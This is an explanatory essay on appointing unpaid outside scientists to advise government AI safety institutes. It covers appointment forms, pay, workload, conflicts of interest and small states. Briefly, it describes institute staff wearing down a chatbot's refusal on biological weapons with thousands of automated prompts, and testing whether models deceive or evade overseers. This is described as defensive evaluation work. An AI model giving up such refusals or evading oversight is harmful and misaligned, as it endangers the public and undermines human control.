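# Unpaid Outside Scientists as Government Advisers on AI Safety

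## What unpaid science advisers and AI safety institutes are

An unpaid adviser is a person from outside government whom a government body formally appoints to advise it without a fee or salary, though the body may repay expenses. Scientists in this role keep their jobs at a university, a company or a research charity and advise for a few hours a month or a few days a year. An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for risks. Unpaid advisers are useful to these institutes because most of the people who understand the newest systems work elsewhere.

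### What an AI safety institute does

Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, rather than AI in general, and no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office tests models but also regulates the AI market. By May 2026 Australia, Canada, China, France, India and Singapore had similar institutes, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express.

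The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, then became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute that November. It has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025. Kyle announced the latest change in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute three functions: testing advanced systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and sharing information among companies, governments, academics and the public. The tests, called evaluations, cover whether a model could help an attacker build a weapon or break into a network, how well its safeguards hold, what harm it might do to society, and whether it could deceive or evade its overseers. A New York Times reporter watched four of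 the institute's staff test a chatbot that at first refused to discuss making a biological weapon. They sent it thousands of automated prompts until it stopped refusing. The staff pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness.

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100, and it can award over £15 million in research grants. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive about $10 million in 2026.

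### Why the knowledge sits outside the state

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that eleven weeks later its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier. Combined experience is a crude measure of what a team can do, but the starting count of one researcher is hard to dispute. Hogarth also described these researchers as some of the hardest people in the world to hire, given how much money they were then being offered.

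Besides being unpaid, outside scientists mostly do not know how a company trained its model or what its own tests found. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that the leading companies did most of this work internally, and that no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results. Developers had no clear way to tell the government what they knew. Competition law and worries about intellectual property also limited what firms could tell one another.

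Universities have different expertise from companies. Academics work on how to design a test and what conclusions its results can support, and they can pursue research that companies have little reason to fund. The institute's current leadership includes people from both backgrounds. One research director, Chris Summerfield, leads a laboratory at Oxford, and another, Pawan Mudigonda, came from Google DeepMind.

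The British institute was short of almost all staff in 2023 and needed outsiders to help fill the gap. It now has over 100 technical staff and no longer needs outsiders for that reason, but it still has no right to see companies' models, which they share voluntarily. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* carried a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. It also carried a government spokesperson's statement that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only the week before. Outside scientists can help an institute understand test results, but they can't give it access to a model that a company withholds.

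### Employees, secondees, consultants, grant holders and advisers

Outside experts can work with government in several ways, and the word "adviser" is used loosely for all of them. An employee takes a salary from the state and works under its direction, as Rajkumar did. A secondee works inside government for a time but remains employed by another organisation. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, co-founders of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, joined the Taskforce this way to develop tests of AI's social effects. A paid consultant does a defined piece of work for the government for a fee. A grant holder receives public money for a research project and owes the funder research rather than advice. An unpaid adviser receives no salary, fee or grant for the role and has no line manager in the department, but owes it an honest opinion on the questions in the remit.

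Holding a university post alongside a government role does not show whether someone is an unpaid outside adviser. Yarin Gal remained an associate professor at Oxford when he became the Taskforce's research director in 2023, but a research director helps run the organisation. David Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped the Taskforce scope its research programme. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* called this a "consultative role", which could describe an unpaid adviser or a paid consultant. In September 2026 Jade Leung gave up full-time posts, including chief technology officer of the institute, to become its vice-chair and a security adviser, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) did not mention pay.

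"Unpaid" also means only that the government does not pay the adviser. Someone else usually does, and who that is may influence the advice more than the lack of a government fee.

In American law, a special government employee is someone a federal body appoints to temporary duties for at most 130 days a year, with or without pay, so an unpaid scientist can still legally be an employee. A pay waiver is a written promise, made before work starts, not to claim payment from the government.

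### What makes an appointment formal

Officials often call professors for advice, and some of the best advice probably comes that way. Unlike these informal calls, a formal appointment comes with a letter, a remit and a public record.

The letter sets out what the adviser must and must not do. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025. A minister told Parliament that the role was unpaid, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). He still had to declare his private interests and those of close family, review the declaration every year, get agreement before taking any new paid or unpaid job, and keep what he learned confidential, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*.

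A remit states what the adviser is to advise on, whom the advice goes to and for how long. A good short example is the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025), the terms of reference for a panel that advises on the government's own use of AI. Members are unpaid and give the equivalent of one to two hours a month for a one-year term. The full panel meets at least once a quarter. A secretariat, the paid staff who organise an advisory body, writes the agendas, supplies the papers and tracks actions. Secretariats commonly check members' interests as well. The terms date from July 2025 and provide for 8 to 12 outside members. The panel first met more than seven months later, on 2 March 2026, and by then had 14 and an independent chair, according to the Government Digital Service's page on the *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*.

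Many British advisers hold a direct ministerial appointment. *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, defines this as a ministerial appointment to a non-statutory office, usually short-term and advisory. The department keeps a public register of these appointees' interests, which lets people outside government see who is advising it.

In practice the record can be late and incomplete. Clifford joined the institute's advisory board on 3 November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) shows that the department published his declaration on 10 October 2024, the day it answered a freedom of information request for it. In December 2025 a parliamentary question requested the pay, time commitment and end date of every direct ministerial appointee in the department. The minister's reply, in Parallel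 Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), listed 26 days a year for Yoshua Bengio as chair of the International AI Safety Report, 10 for Hogarth as the institute's chair and two for each of three "AI Ambassadors". It gave no pay figure, including zero, for anyone.

### Advising and deciding

An adviser offers evidence and judgement, while a minister or official makes the decision and answers for it. Under the Government Digital Service's terms for its panel, members have no executive function and ministers choose whether to act on their advice. The Ministry of Defence likewise gives its AI ethics panel no decision-making authority.

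The British institute is itself an adviser. It does not certify any system as safe, and it has no responsibility for whether a company releases one. When the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the trends report was not meant to make policy recommendations. So a scientist who advises the institute is two steps away from any decision. The scientist advises the institute's staff, who brief ministers. Ministers then make policy, and companies decide about their own models.

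Events in November 2026 illustrated the second of those steps. The institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. It thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but called this view highly uncertain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham took the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement on four guardrails, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The scientists assessed the danger, and Burnham chose the response. This division leaves the politician to defend the policy, though it is never complete, because the scientists' choice of which danger to describe also narrows the responses that look sensible.

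### Two British examples

In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce named the first seven members of an expert advisory board. Three were serving officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal; Paul Christiano, who co-founded the Alignment Research Centre; Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising doctor and medical leader; and Clifford, as vice-chair. The University of Birmingham, where Stokes-Lampard was a professor, said members would play an active part in the Taskforce's work on risks, capabilities and public sector use.

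The available evidence doesn't show whether members of this board, which people sometimes take as the model of unpaid advice on AI safety, were paid. Neither the Taskforce's announcement of the members, nor the press coverage, nor Birmingham's own notice mentioned pay. The department's record of Clifford's seat on the board gives a start date but no terms of payment, and the minister's statement that he was unpaid concerned his later job as AI Opportunities Adviser. The three officials already had government posts. The board is still good evidence that the institute's forerunner wanted outside advice.

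The board's later history is also unclear. In its *Fourth progress report*, the AI Security Institute thanked the board for a year's support, and a register of July 2025 still listed Clifford as its vice-chair. In November 2026 the institute's public description named its chair, vice-chair and directors but no advisory board. That omission does not prove that the board has closed. Outside advice continues in the Alignment Project, the institute's programme for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The project has its own expert board, which includes Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

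David Dalrymple, a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, is a clearer case on pay. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025), dated 21 July, lists Dalrymple's role at the UK AI Security Institute under the heading "Advisor (unpaid)". The 2023 register already listed Dalrymple as an unpaid adviser to the Taskforce, and ARIA (2026) still listed the role in January of that year. The role has therefore lasted more than two years and continued through two changes to the body's name.

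ARIA's July 2025 entry gives no remit, hours or dates for Dalrymple's role, and it comes from the adviser's employer, not the institute receiving the advice. ARIA is itself a public body, so Dalrymple is an outsider to the institute more than to the state. The entry also lists four other unpaid advisory roles and a consultancy.

### Interests, and the choices ahead

A list like that matters because an adviser may have a conflict of interest, meaning that a private interest could affect the advice, or that people could reasonably think so. A declaration of interests is the adviser's written list of jobs, holdings, funding and other ties that bear on the role. Recusal means withdrawing from a discussion or decision because of a conflict. A conflict waiver is official permission to take part in a matter despite a declared financial interest.

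Conflicts of interest are built into AI advice because the companies an institute tests also employ, fund or court many of the people best able to advise it. Interests can also change. In 2026 Clifford took a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to stay on as ARIA's chair. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether some conflicts are too significant for recusal to manage.

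An official who wants outside scientists therefore faces a series of choices, and the early ones limit the later ones. The official must first decide whether unpaid advisers can meet the need, and then whether to appoint individuals, a panel that meets, or a college of experts whom the department consults as questions arise. The official must then find and select the scientists, and settle their legal status, their duty of confidentiality and what they may see. After that, the official must find out each scientist's ties to AI companies and funders, and decide what to do about any conflicts of interest. Finally, the official must decide how to get the advice to policymakers and how to tell whether it made any difference.

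## Deciding whether unpaid advisers can meet the need

Unpaid advisers who can spare a few days a year can do some of an AI safety institute's work, but not most of it. Araujo and colleagues divided the work of the first institutes into research, standards, and cooperation with companies and other governments, with testing of AI systems as part of all three. Volunteers can help with parts of each. An official can start by asking of each task how long it takes, how soon it has to be finished and who will answer for the result.

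### Tasks that fit into a few days a year

Unpaid scientists are probably most useful for checking methods. Suppose an institute plans to measure whether a chatbot helps novices with dangerous biology. A statistician who reads the plan may notice that it has no comparison group working without the chatbot, or that 20 participants are too few to show a difference. Reading the plan takes an afternoon, and it could save the staff weeks of work on a test that couldn't show whether the chatbot helps.

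Britain has run a service like this since 2015. The Evaluation and Trial Advice Panel, a group of specialists in measuring whether policies work, gives free advice to civil servants and local government, according to the UK Government's *The Evaluation and Trial Advice Panel (ETAP)*. Officials send a question about method, and a unit of paid staff matches it with panel members, who write a review or go through the plan with the team in a small group. The members are unpaid and have advised on more than 230 projects, about 20 a year, according to the Institute for Government's *Government and academia* (2026), a think tank's study of how officials use researchers. This record shows that a panel can keep finding volunteers for a decade when the questions are narrow and paid staff do the organising, though it doesn't show how much the projects improved.

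Challenging an assumption also takes little time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) advertised for unpaid experts to scrutinise the assumptions, problem definitions and financial models behind its projects, and to point out risks early. *Government and academia* (McAlary, Grama and Sigdel, 2026) describes networks of experts as one of the routes to academic advice that officials value most, particularly when making policy under pressure. Exploratory conversations with these experts help a team frame a problem and test its assumptions before more formal work begins. An adviser can also name other experts. Someone who has worked in a field for 20 years often knows which of several research groups does careful work, and can say so in a ten-minute call.

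Unpaid advisers are less able to help with running tests. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute described an experiment on whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. It also studied whether filtering the training data of a downloadable biological model can make it safer. The filtering worked, but further training could undo it. An outside biologist could have questioned the choice of tools in a morning, but doing the experiments takes engineers, computers and secure access to models for much longer. The Institute lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing among its resources, and an adviser working from a university office has nothing comparable.

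Most tasks therefore split into a short part for an outsider and a long part for staff.

| Task | What an adviser can do in a day or less | What staff have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Read the plan and name missing controls | Build the test, run it and repeat it |
| Interpreting results | Judge whether the data support the conclusion | Analyse the data and look for errors |
| Publishing a report | Comment on a draft | Write it, correct it and answer for it |
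| Responding to a new model | Suggest who understands an unfamiliar risk | Be available that week, at any hour |
| Working with other countries | Introduce researchers to each other | Negotiate and keep agreements going |

Being on call is the hardest of these to get from a volunteer. A professor with an exam to mark can reasonably refuse a Monday request for an answer by Wednesday, and an institute that depends on that answer has no recourse.

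### What 71 volunteers add up to

The 71 members of DSIT's College of Experts each volunteer up to five days a year, according to the University of Liverpool (2026), which has two computer scientists in the college. Together, the members supply at most 355 days a year, equivalent to about 1.6 full-time employees working about 220 days each.

The college also serves the whole department. DSIT recruited for 16 policy areas, including semiconductors, space and AI security. An even split would give each area 22 days, enough for 44 half-day requests. The AI Security Institute's technical staff of more than 100 work at least 22,000 days a year in total. The American institute had around a dozen staff in 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues. That amounts to about 2,600 working days a year, more than seven times the college's total.

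These figures are rough. Members give at most five days each and will spend some of that time reading background papers, so the useful total is probably lower. But the department doesn't have to split the days evenly, and a member who works on AI can help with cyber security too. If 15 of the 71 members spent all five days on AI security, the institute would get 75 days, or about a third of one employee's working year.

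A small panel with a single subject can match that share. The Government Digital Service's panel on responsible AI has 14 members, who each give one to two hours a month. Together they give 168 to 336 hours a year, or 22 to 45 working days, all on AI.

Advisers also use up staff time. Someone has to turn a vague worry into a question, find the right member, send the papers and take the answer back to the team. McAlary and colleagues recommend that departments set aside staff for this, and argue that a relatively small investment can have an outsized effect. But if one official worked full time on a college of 71, the department would use 220 days of staff time to obtain at most 355 days of advice. That is a poor return in hours alone, but the department also gains access to 71 specialists, most of whom it could never hire and would not need all year. A college therefore makes sense when an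 institute lacks specific expertise, but does very little to relieve a general shortage of staff.

### States with few experts

A small or poor state may need outside advisers more than Britain does but have fewer people to ask. The handful of local researchers who understand advanced AI already have jobs, and the government may have nobody who can judge their advice.

Hallett (2025), the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, documented how such a shortage affected science advice in Northern Ireland and Wales. Ian Young had been chief scientific adviser to Northern Ireland's Department of Health since 2015. The post was part-time, with no deputy or supporting staff, and the government as a whole had no chief scientific adviser. Young was on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March 2020, as the pandemic arrived. The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) was producing papers throughout,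 but nobody in Northern Ireland had the job of telling ministers what they meant for Northern Ireland. On 27 April, Young set up a group to do this. Michael McBride, the chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that small jurisdictions risk having too many single points of failure. Hallett added that very few people, if any, were in a position to challenge the advisers.

An unpaid appointment would not have solved either problem. A volunteer can also fall ill, and is less likely to have a deputy. In Wales, volunteers did some of the epidemic modelling. Michael Gravenor, a professor of biostatistics at Swansea University, told the Inquiry that a team there worked without payment until August 2021, and that this would not be feasible again.

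Both governments could at least rely on the UK government for help. A poorer country with the same shortage may have no larger government to turn to, so it is probably worse off than either of them. Its few AI researchers are also likely to be the people who teach the next ones, and every unpaid day they give a ministry takes time away from teaching.

The obvious remedy is to recruit advisers from abroad, which large states also do. Britain, for example, put Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montréal, on the Taskforce's advisory board. For a smaller country, scientists who have emigrated are natural candidates because they know its language and institutions, and some will help unpaid out of attachment to it. But they have employers elsewhere, often in the countries where the AI companies are, and those employers' confidentiality rules may stop them from sharing what they know.

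Advice prepared for another government also tends to fit that government's circumstances. Early in the pandemic, Wales simply took about 5% of the UK estimates as its own. Northern Ireland found that UK modelling generally lagged behind local work, which used newer data. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's First Minister, thought SAGE's advice was not tailored enough to Scotland, and Scottish ministers could not question its scientists directly, so the Scottish Government set up its own group. The same could easily happen with AI. A foreign expert can explain what a new model can do, but may know little about how a country's hospitals or banks would use it. Araujo and colleagues noted that in India much of the discussion concerned AI in health, education and agriculture, which the first institutes had not been set up to study.

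Relying on borrowed advisers becomes risky when a government can no longer tell good advice from bad, or would have nobody left if one adviser withdrew. Drawing on scientists from more than one country helps, as does pairing each of them with a local researcher. The most important safeguard is probably a permanent official who understands the subject well enough to question the advisers and doubt their answers. Northern Ireland moved in this direction in June 2024, when it created a post of Chief Scientific and Technology Adviser and a network of experts for the postholder to chair.

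States can also share advisers. The United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* announced 40 scientists who will serve for three years in a personal capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres said their work would let all member states take part on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity. The panel's shared assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and effects should spare small governments from reading thousands of papers, but they won't cover whether a ministry should approve a specific system.

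The European Union has a mechanism for questions that specific. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which enforce the AI Act on their own territory, and some of them have few technical staff. Under Article 14 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an authority can ask for help from a shared scientific panel of up to 60 experts. The procedure works like this:

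1. The authority states what it wants help with, and shows that the help is necessary and proportionate. The request must concern its enforcement of the AI Act.
2. The EU's AI Office weighs the request against the panel's available capacity and the need to give all member states effective access to experts.
3. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission appoints three panel members to the task, one as rapporteur, who leads it, and two as contributors. If it refuses, it has to give reasons.
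4. The AI Office has two weeks to process the request. The two weeks start only when the request is complete, so a demand for more information delays them.

The two-week limit applies to the decision on the request, and the advice may take much longer. With three experts on each task, a full panel of 60 could handle 20 tasks at once if each expert took only one, which is fewer than one task for each of the 27 member states. The panel also works for the AI Office and can raise alerts on its own initiative. Article 14 is still valuable to a small state because it gives the state the right to ask and to get a reasoned answer. But an authority with nobody who understands AI will struggle to write a request that passes the first step.

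### What SAGE asked of unpaid scientists

The best evidence on the limits of unpaid advice comes from SAGE during Covid-19. The government convenes SAGE in emergencies and chooses its scientists to suit each one. Before 2020, most emergencies had needed no more than five meetings, according to the Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis* (2020). For Covid-19, SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, roughly once a week, and more than 350 scientists contributed.

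Hallett found that most of the outside scientists were unpaid and did this work on top of their existing jobs. SAGE and its sub-groups produced more than 360 working papers in 2020, and members reported working evenings and weekends for months. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, called the workload "enormous and unrelenting". Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling sub-group, said its members coped by working longer days, which may have harmed their performance as well as themselves. Relying on unpaid advisers may therefore have reduced the quality of the advice, although Hallett judged that SAGE's advice stayed good throughout.

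The burden extended beyond the advisers themselves. A committee of MPs noted that junior researchers and technicians shared the work, according to Times Higher Education's *Put Sage scientists on special contracts, MPs told*. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs in March 2022 that the number of meetings had taken "a big toll" on the academics, as Research Professional News' *Chief scientific adviser says volume of meetings took its toll* reported. Officials had reached a similar view during the emergency. In a paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released, they described the demands on participants as unsustainable in the long term.

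The government agreed to fund replacements for SAGE academics' teaching, and UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, supported some of the modelling. Catherine Noakes, an engineer who chaired another sub-group, told the Inquiry that the money to buy out academics' time was far less than the value of the hours they gave. She also felt that some in government forgot that the academics had university jobs. Edmunds's group had an award that lasted at most 18 months, though the epidemic lasted more than two years.

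The government could expand its own staff quickly. The secretariat that supported SAGE grew from seven people in January 2020 to more than 100 by the end of February, working in shifts around the clock, but the scientists it supported had no one to relieve them.

Hallett concluded that relying on goodwill or extreme workloads was "not a credible, sustainable or fair way of accessing critical advice". She recommended standard terms for all participants, including payment when advising takes them away from their main job. The UK Government (2026) promised to review its terms by 2027 and to write guidance on when universities, companies and other employers may receive compensation. This is narrower than Hallett's recommendation because the government has so far not promised any payments, and compensation would go to employers only for staff who contribute extensively during long emergencies.

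None of this proves that unpaid advice fails. Some modellers told the Institute for Government that they would have studied the epidemic anyway. Reviewing three test plans a year is also a much smaller commitment than attending weekly meetings for two years. The trouble with SAGE was that a small commitment grew into a large one without anyone changing the terms. The same could happen to an institute's advisers in an AI emergency, because the institute would first call the people who had been reviewing its test plans. The terms of an appointment for five days a year should therefore state what happens if more days are needed.

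### The price of paying

Paying for advice on this scale would cost little. The Department for Transport offers academics in its college of experts £300 a day for projects of up to 30 days, according to the Institute for Government. At that rate, all 355 days of DSIT's college would cost £106,500 a year, and the 22 days for AI security about £6,700. The AI Security Institute's annual budget is £66 million. The day rate dates from 2023 and excludes the work of administering contracts, and a university might want more for a professor's time, but even at three times the price, cost would be a weak reason not to pay.

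Speed is a better reason to use unpaid advisers. Paying someone usually requires a contract, and McAlary and colleagues found that officials often regard government procurement as too slow and cumbersome. An unpaid adviser can answer an email the same afternoon. Departments can also find plenty of willing people. Nearly 1,200 applied for the 71 places in DSIT's college, which suggests that for five days a year the lack of a fee puts off few people in a position to apply, although application numbers give no information about those who did not apply.

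The main argument for paying advisers is that an official can hold a contractor to a deadline and a specification, but can only remind a volunteer of them. This matters more for longer tasks.

### Who can afford to serve unpaid

A professor with a permanent post can usually take five days a year from a flexible timetable. British universities have a financial reason to allow this. The government's assessment of university research helps decide how much money each university gets, and engagement and impact will count for 25% of the 2029 round. Public money therefore indirectly pays for part of this unpaid advice.

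Advising without pay is harder for a researcher on a two-year contract, who needs publications to get the next job, or for someone self-employed, who loses a day's income for each day of advice. People who look after children or relatives often cannot work in the evening. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SAGE's behavioural science group, told the Inquiry that only people who could free up substantial time from their jobs and home commitments could contribute much. Yardley was describing an emergency, and five days a year will exclude far fewer people. But DSIT said its ideal candidate was a mid-to-late-career professional, so its unpaid college was already looking for the people best able to work unpaid. The Institute for Government advises departments to include researchers at different levels of seniority and not to rely too heavily on senior ones.

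An institute that pays its advisers nothing may end up hearing mainly from tenured academics and from industry. This matters particularly for advice on AI, because many of the people who do the hands-on work of building and testing the newest systems are in their twenties and thirties. A panel of senior professors may know a great deal about designing experiments but have much less experience of getting a current model to misbehave. Company staff could fill that gap, and their employers can easily afford to lend them, but those employers also have the most to gain from the institute's conclusions.

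### Whether lack of pay makes advice more independent

The argument that unpaid status protects independence is that an adviser with no fee to lose can say unwelcome things and walk away, and the public may trust such a person more. The government seems to take this argument seriously, since it insisted that any compensation for SAGE must protect the group's independence.

Some evidence suggests that government money can make people cautious. McAlary and colleagues describe the What Works Centres, which assess evidence on public services and often rely on government funding, as balancing their independence against the danger of upsetting the government and losing that funding. But the centres depend on government for their existence, whereas five days at Transport's rate come to £1,500 a year, which few professors would miss.

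Other things an unpaid adviser receives or hopes for may matter more than a fee. The AI Security Institute also awards research grants, and a scientist whose laboratory wants one has much more to lose than a day rate. DSIT offers its volunteers a respected network, visibility in government decision-making and letters acknowledging their contribution. People who value such access may soften their criticism to keep it, whether or not they are paid.

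Working outside government seems to have helped SAGE members ask difficult questions. More than half of the members were civil servants, and the Institute for Government argued in 2020 that they had conflicted loyalties and could not always ask the difficult questions that external members could. A professor who received a modest fee would still work outside government. The SAGE evidence can't show whether the fee would change the advice, because most of the external members were unpaid and there was no paid group to compare them with.

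The European Commission treats pay and independence as separate matters. It pays members of its scientific panel for tasks that the AI Office requests, and it bars them from working for or contracting with an AI provider in ways that could affect their independence. This is a more direct way to protect independence than not paying advisers. An official worried about independence should look at who employs and funds the adviser, and base the decision about pay mainly on how much time the work takes.

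### Choosing between unpaid advisers, paid advisers and staff

The official can ask the questions below about each task, in this order. The limits of 5 and 30 days follow current practice in British departments, and an institute elsewhere might set different ones.

1. **Does the task need someone to run tests, write the main report or answer for the result?** If so, it needs staff. A secondee will do if the need is temporary. Britain's research funder, for example, pays for 18-month fellowships inside government, according to the UK Government's *Routes for academic engagement with Government*.
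2. **Would a delay of two or three weeks do harm?** If so, the institute needs staff, or a paid adviser whose contract guarantees a quick reply.
3. **How many days a year will each person spend on it, including reading?** Up to 5 can be unpaid. Between 5 and 30 the institute should pay. Above 30 it should consider a part-time post or a secondment.
4. **Can the people it most needs afford to say yes?** If the best person is a junior researcher, is self-employed or works in a poorer country, the institute should offer a fee even for two days.
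5. **Does an official have time to frame the question and use the answer?** If nobody does, the institute should find that official before it appoints any advisers.

An institute might want to know whether a chatbot could help people carry out cyber attacks. Four outside specialists could each spend a day and a half criticising the test plan and the draft results. This work suits unpaid advisers because it takes six days in total and can wait a fortnight. A 25-day review of everything already published on the subject would cost £7,500 at Transport's rate, and the institute should pay for it. Staff should build the test, run it on an unreleased model and tell the company what went wrong. A small state that cannot hire such staff would do better to use another institute's published results and spend its money on one permanent official who can read them critically.

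## Choosing the form of appointment

Governments mostly use four forms of appointment for outside scientists: a single named adviser, a college of experts, a standing panel that meets regularly, and an international panel that serves many governments. The form largely determines who chooses the questions and whether the government gets one agreed answer or several opinions.

### The named adviser

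A British minister can appoint an adviser directly, without an open competition. The UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026) reserves this route for short, specific, one-off roles. An appointment usually lasts less than 18 months, and the minister can extend it by up to 18 more. The adviser normally gets expenses but no fee, unless the department's most senior official agrees to one.

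The minister sets the questions in a published remit, but the adviser sees a draft first and can suggest changes. A senior civil servant acts as the adviser's sponsor, managing any budget and dealing with the adviser day to day. The advice is the adviser's own and doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

Appointments vary widely in time and pay. Matt Clifford's post as AI Opportunities Adviser took one day a week, according to the ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament, compared with two days a year for the AI Ambassadors. The business department paid a co-chair of its Steel Council £850 a day for 47 days a year, or about £40,000, but its AI champion for advanced manufacturing was unpaid and had no set hours, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2025).

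This form is quick to set up and gives the scientist direct access to the decision-maker. Clifford reported to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025). It also needs few staff. HM Treasury's *Financial Services AI Champions Terms of Reference* gave two volunteers a joint role from 20 January to 30 September 2026 with no dedicated secretariat. Their sponsor had to meet them at least quarterly, which could mean only two or three meetings over eight months.

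The main weakness is that the advice depends so much on whom the minister chooses. AI specialists disagree widely about how soon AI systems could become dangerous, so by picking one of them the minister largely determines what the advice will be. The Institute for Government points out that these appointments are unregulated. The guidance recommends identifying several candidates, but ministers don't have to. A minister can also end the appointment at any time without notice, so an adviser with unwelcome findings has little protection. An official can reduce these risks by proposing two advisers who are known to disagree, or by requiring the adviser to report where other specialists would answer differently.

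Named advisers also tend to acquire other duties. Clifford's remit included an "ambassadorial role" with leading AI companies. That may suit an adviser on economic growth, but a safety adviser who needs the companies' goodwill for that role may find it harder to criticise them.

Short appointments can also become very long. In December 2025 the science department still listed a Life Sciences Champion who had started in January 2011, at 30 days a year. An adviser may still be excellent after 15 years, but is hardly an outsider. The 2026 guidance describes anything beyond the normal limits as exceptionally rare and in need of specific justification.

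### The college of experts

A college is mainly a list of people. Its members may never all meet, and each usually answers questions separately.

DSIT launched its college at the Royal Society on 18 June 2026. The department's chief scientific adviser, Chris Johnson, leads it, according to LSE (2026). Three of the college's members work at LSE. Members give five days a year and receive reasonable expenses but no fee. They are typically asked to join an online meeting with a policy team, take part in a roundtable or review a paper.

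DSIT tied the members' terms to Johnson's, typically up to about 18 months, with a possible extension after a review. This lets the next chief scientific adviser choose a different college. But the department could lose all 71 members at about the same time as Johnson, who knows best how to use them.

The Department for Business and Trade (2026) published terms for its own college on 15 May. Members serve for two years, renewable with the chief scientific adviser's approval, and give no more than five days a year. They too are unpaid, apart from travel expenses. A policy team that wants advice must go through the chief scientific adviser's office, which checks that the question is relevant and picks the most suitable members. Most of those picked answer remotely.

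That office protects members from vague or repeated requests, and it can spot when two teams are asking the same thing. It can also delay requests. A team with a close deadline may prefer to call a professor it already knows, and after a few such calls it may stop using the college.

The most likely way for a college to fail is that the department announces it, publishes the names and then hardly consults anyone. Five days a year from each of DSIT's 71 members amounts to 710 half-days. If policy teams sent in two questions a week and two members spent half a day on each, that would use 208 half-days, less than a third of the total. Most of that work would probably go to members in the busiest subjects, and others might hear nothing all year. Both colleges are too new for anyone to know whether this will happen to them.

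A third British college has terms that address the problem. Government Skills (2026), the part of the Cabinet Office that trains civil servants, also appoints unpaid members for two years, with the option of a third. It promises to try to give them notice of work, a clear specification for each task, enough background to contribute and an explanation of how it will use their input. This is more than most volunteers get, though it does not include telling them afterwards whether their advice changed anything. Government Skills expects members' own institutions to pay for their travel.

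It would also help if the secretariat recorded each quarter how many requests it had received and which members had been given none. The chief scientific adviser could then see within six months whether the college is working, and the secretariat could visit the teams that never send requests or let some members go.

Officials choose which members to ask, which is a weakness even in a busy college. A team could consult four members, receive three warnings and one reassurance, and show the minister only the reassurance. The business department asks members to take "individual and collective ownership" of their insight, but its terms don't provide for a meeting of the whole college where they could agree a common view. The simplest safeguard is to send the minister a written record of everyone the team consulted and what each person advised, along with the team's own recommendation.

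### The standing panel: Canada's example

Canada's AI safety institute has its own advisory panel. The government launched the institute in November 2024 and the panel three months later, according to the Government of Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*. The panel has 10 listed members, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. It advises both the institute and the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, who appoints the members. Members serve for two years and can serve a second term.

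The panel meets every six to eight weeks, or about seven to nine times a year, normally by video. If each meeting took two hours, plus two for reading, a member would give roughly four or five days a year, about the same as the maximum for a member of a British college. Unlike the college's members, the panel's members hear each other. If a computer scientist proposes a test that a security specialist knows how to defeat, the panel can resolve the problem before the institute spends money on the test.

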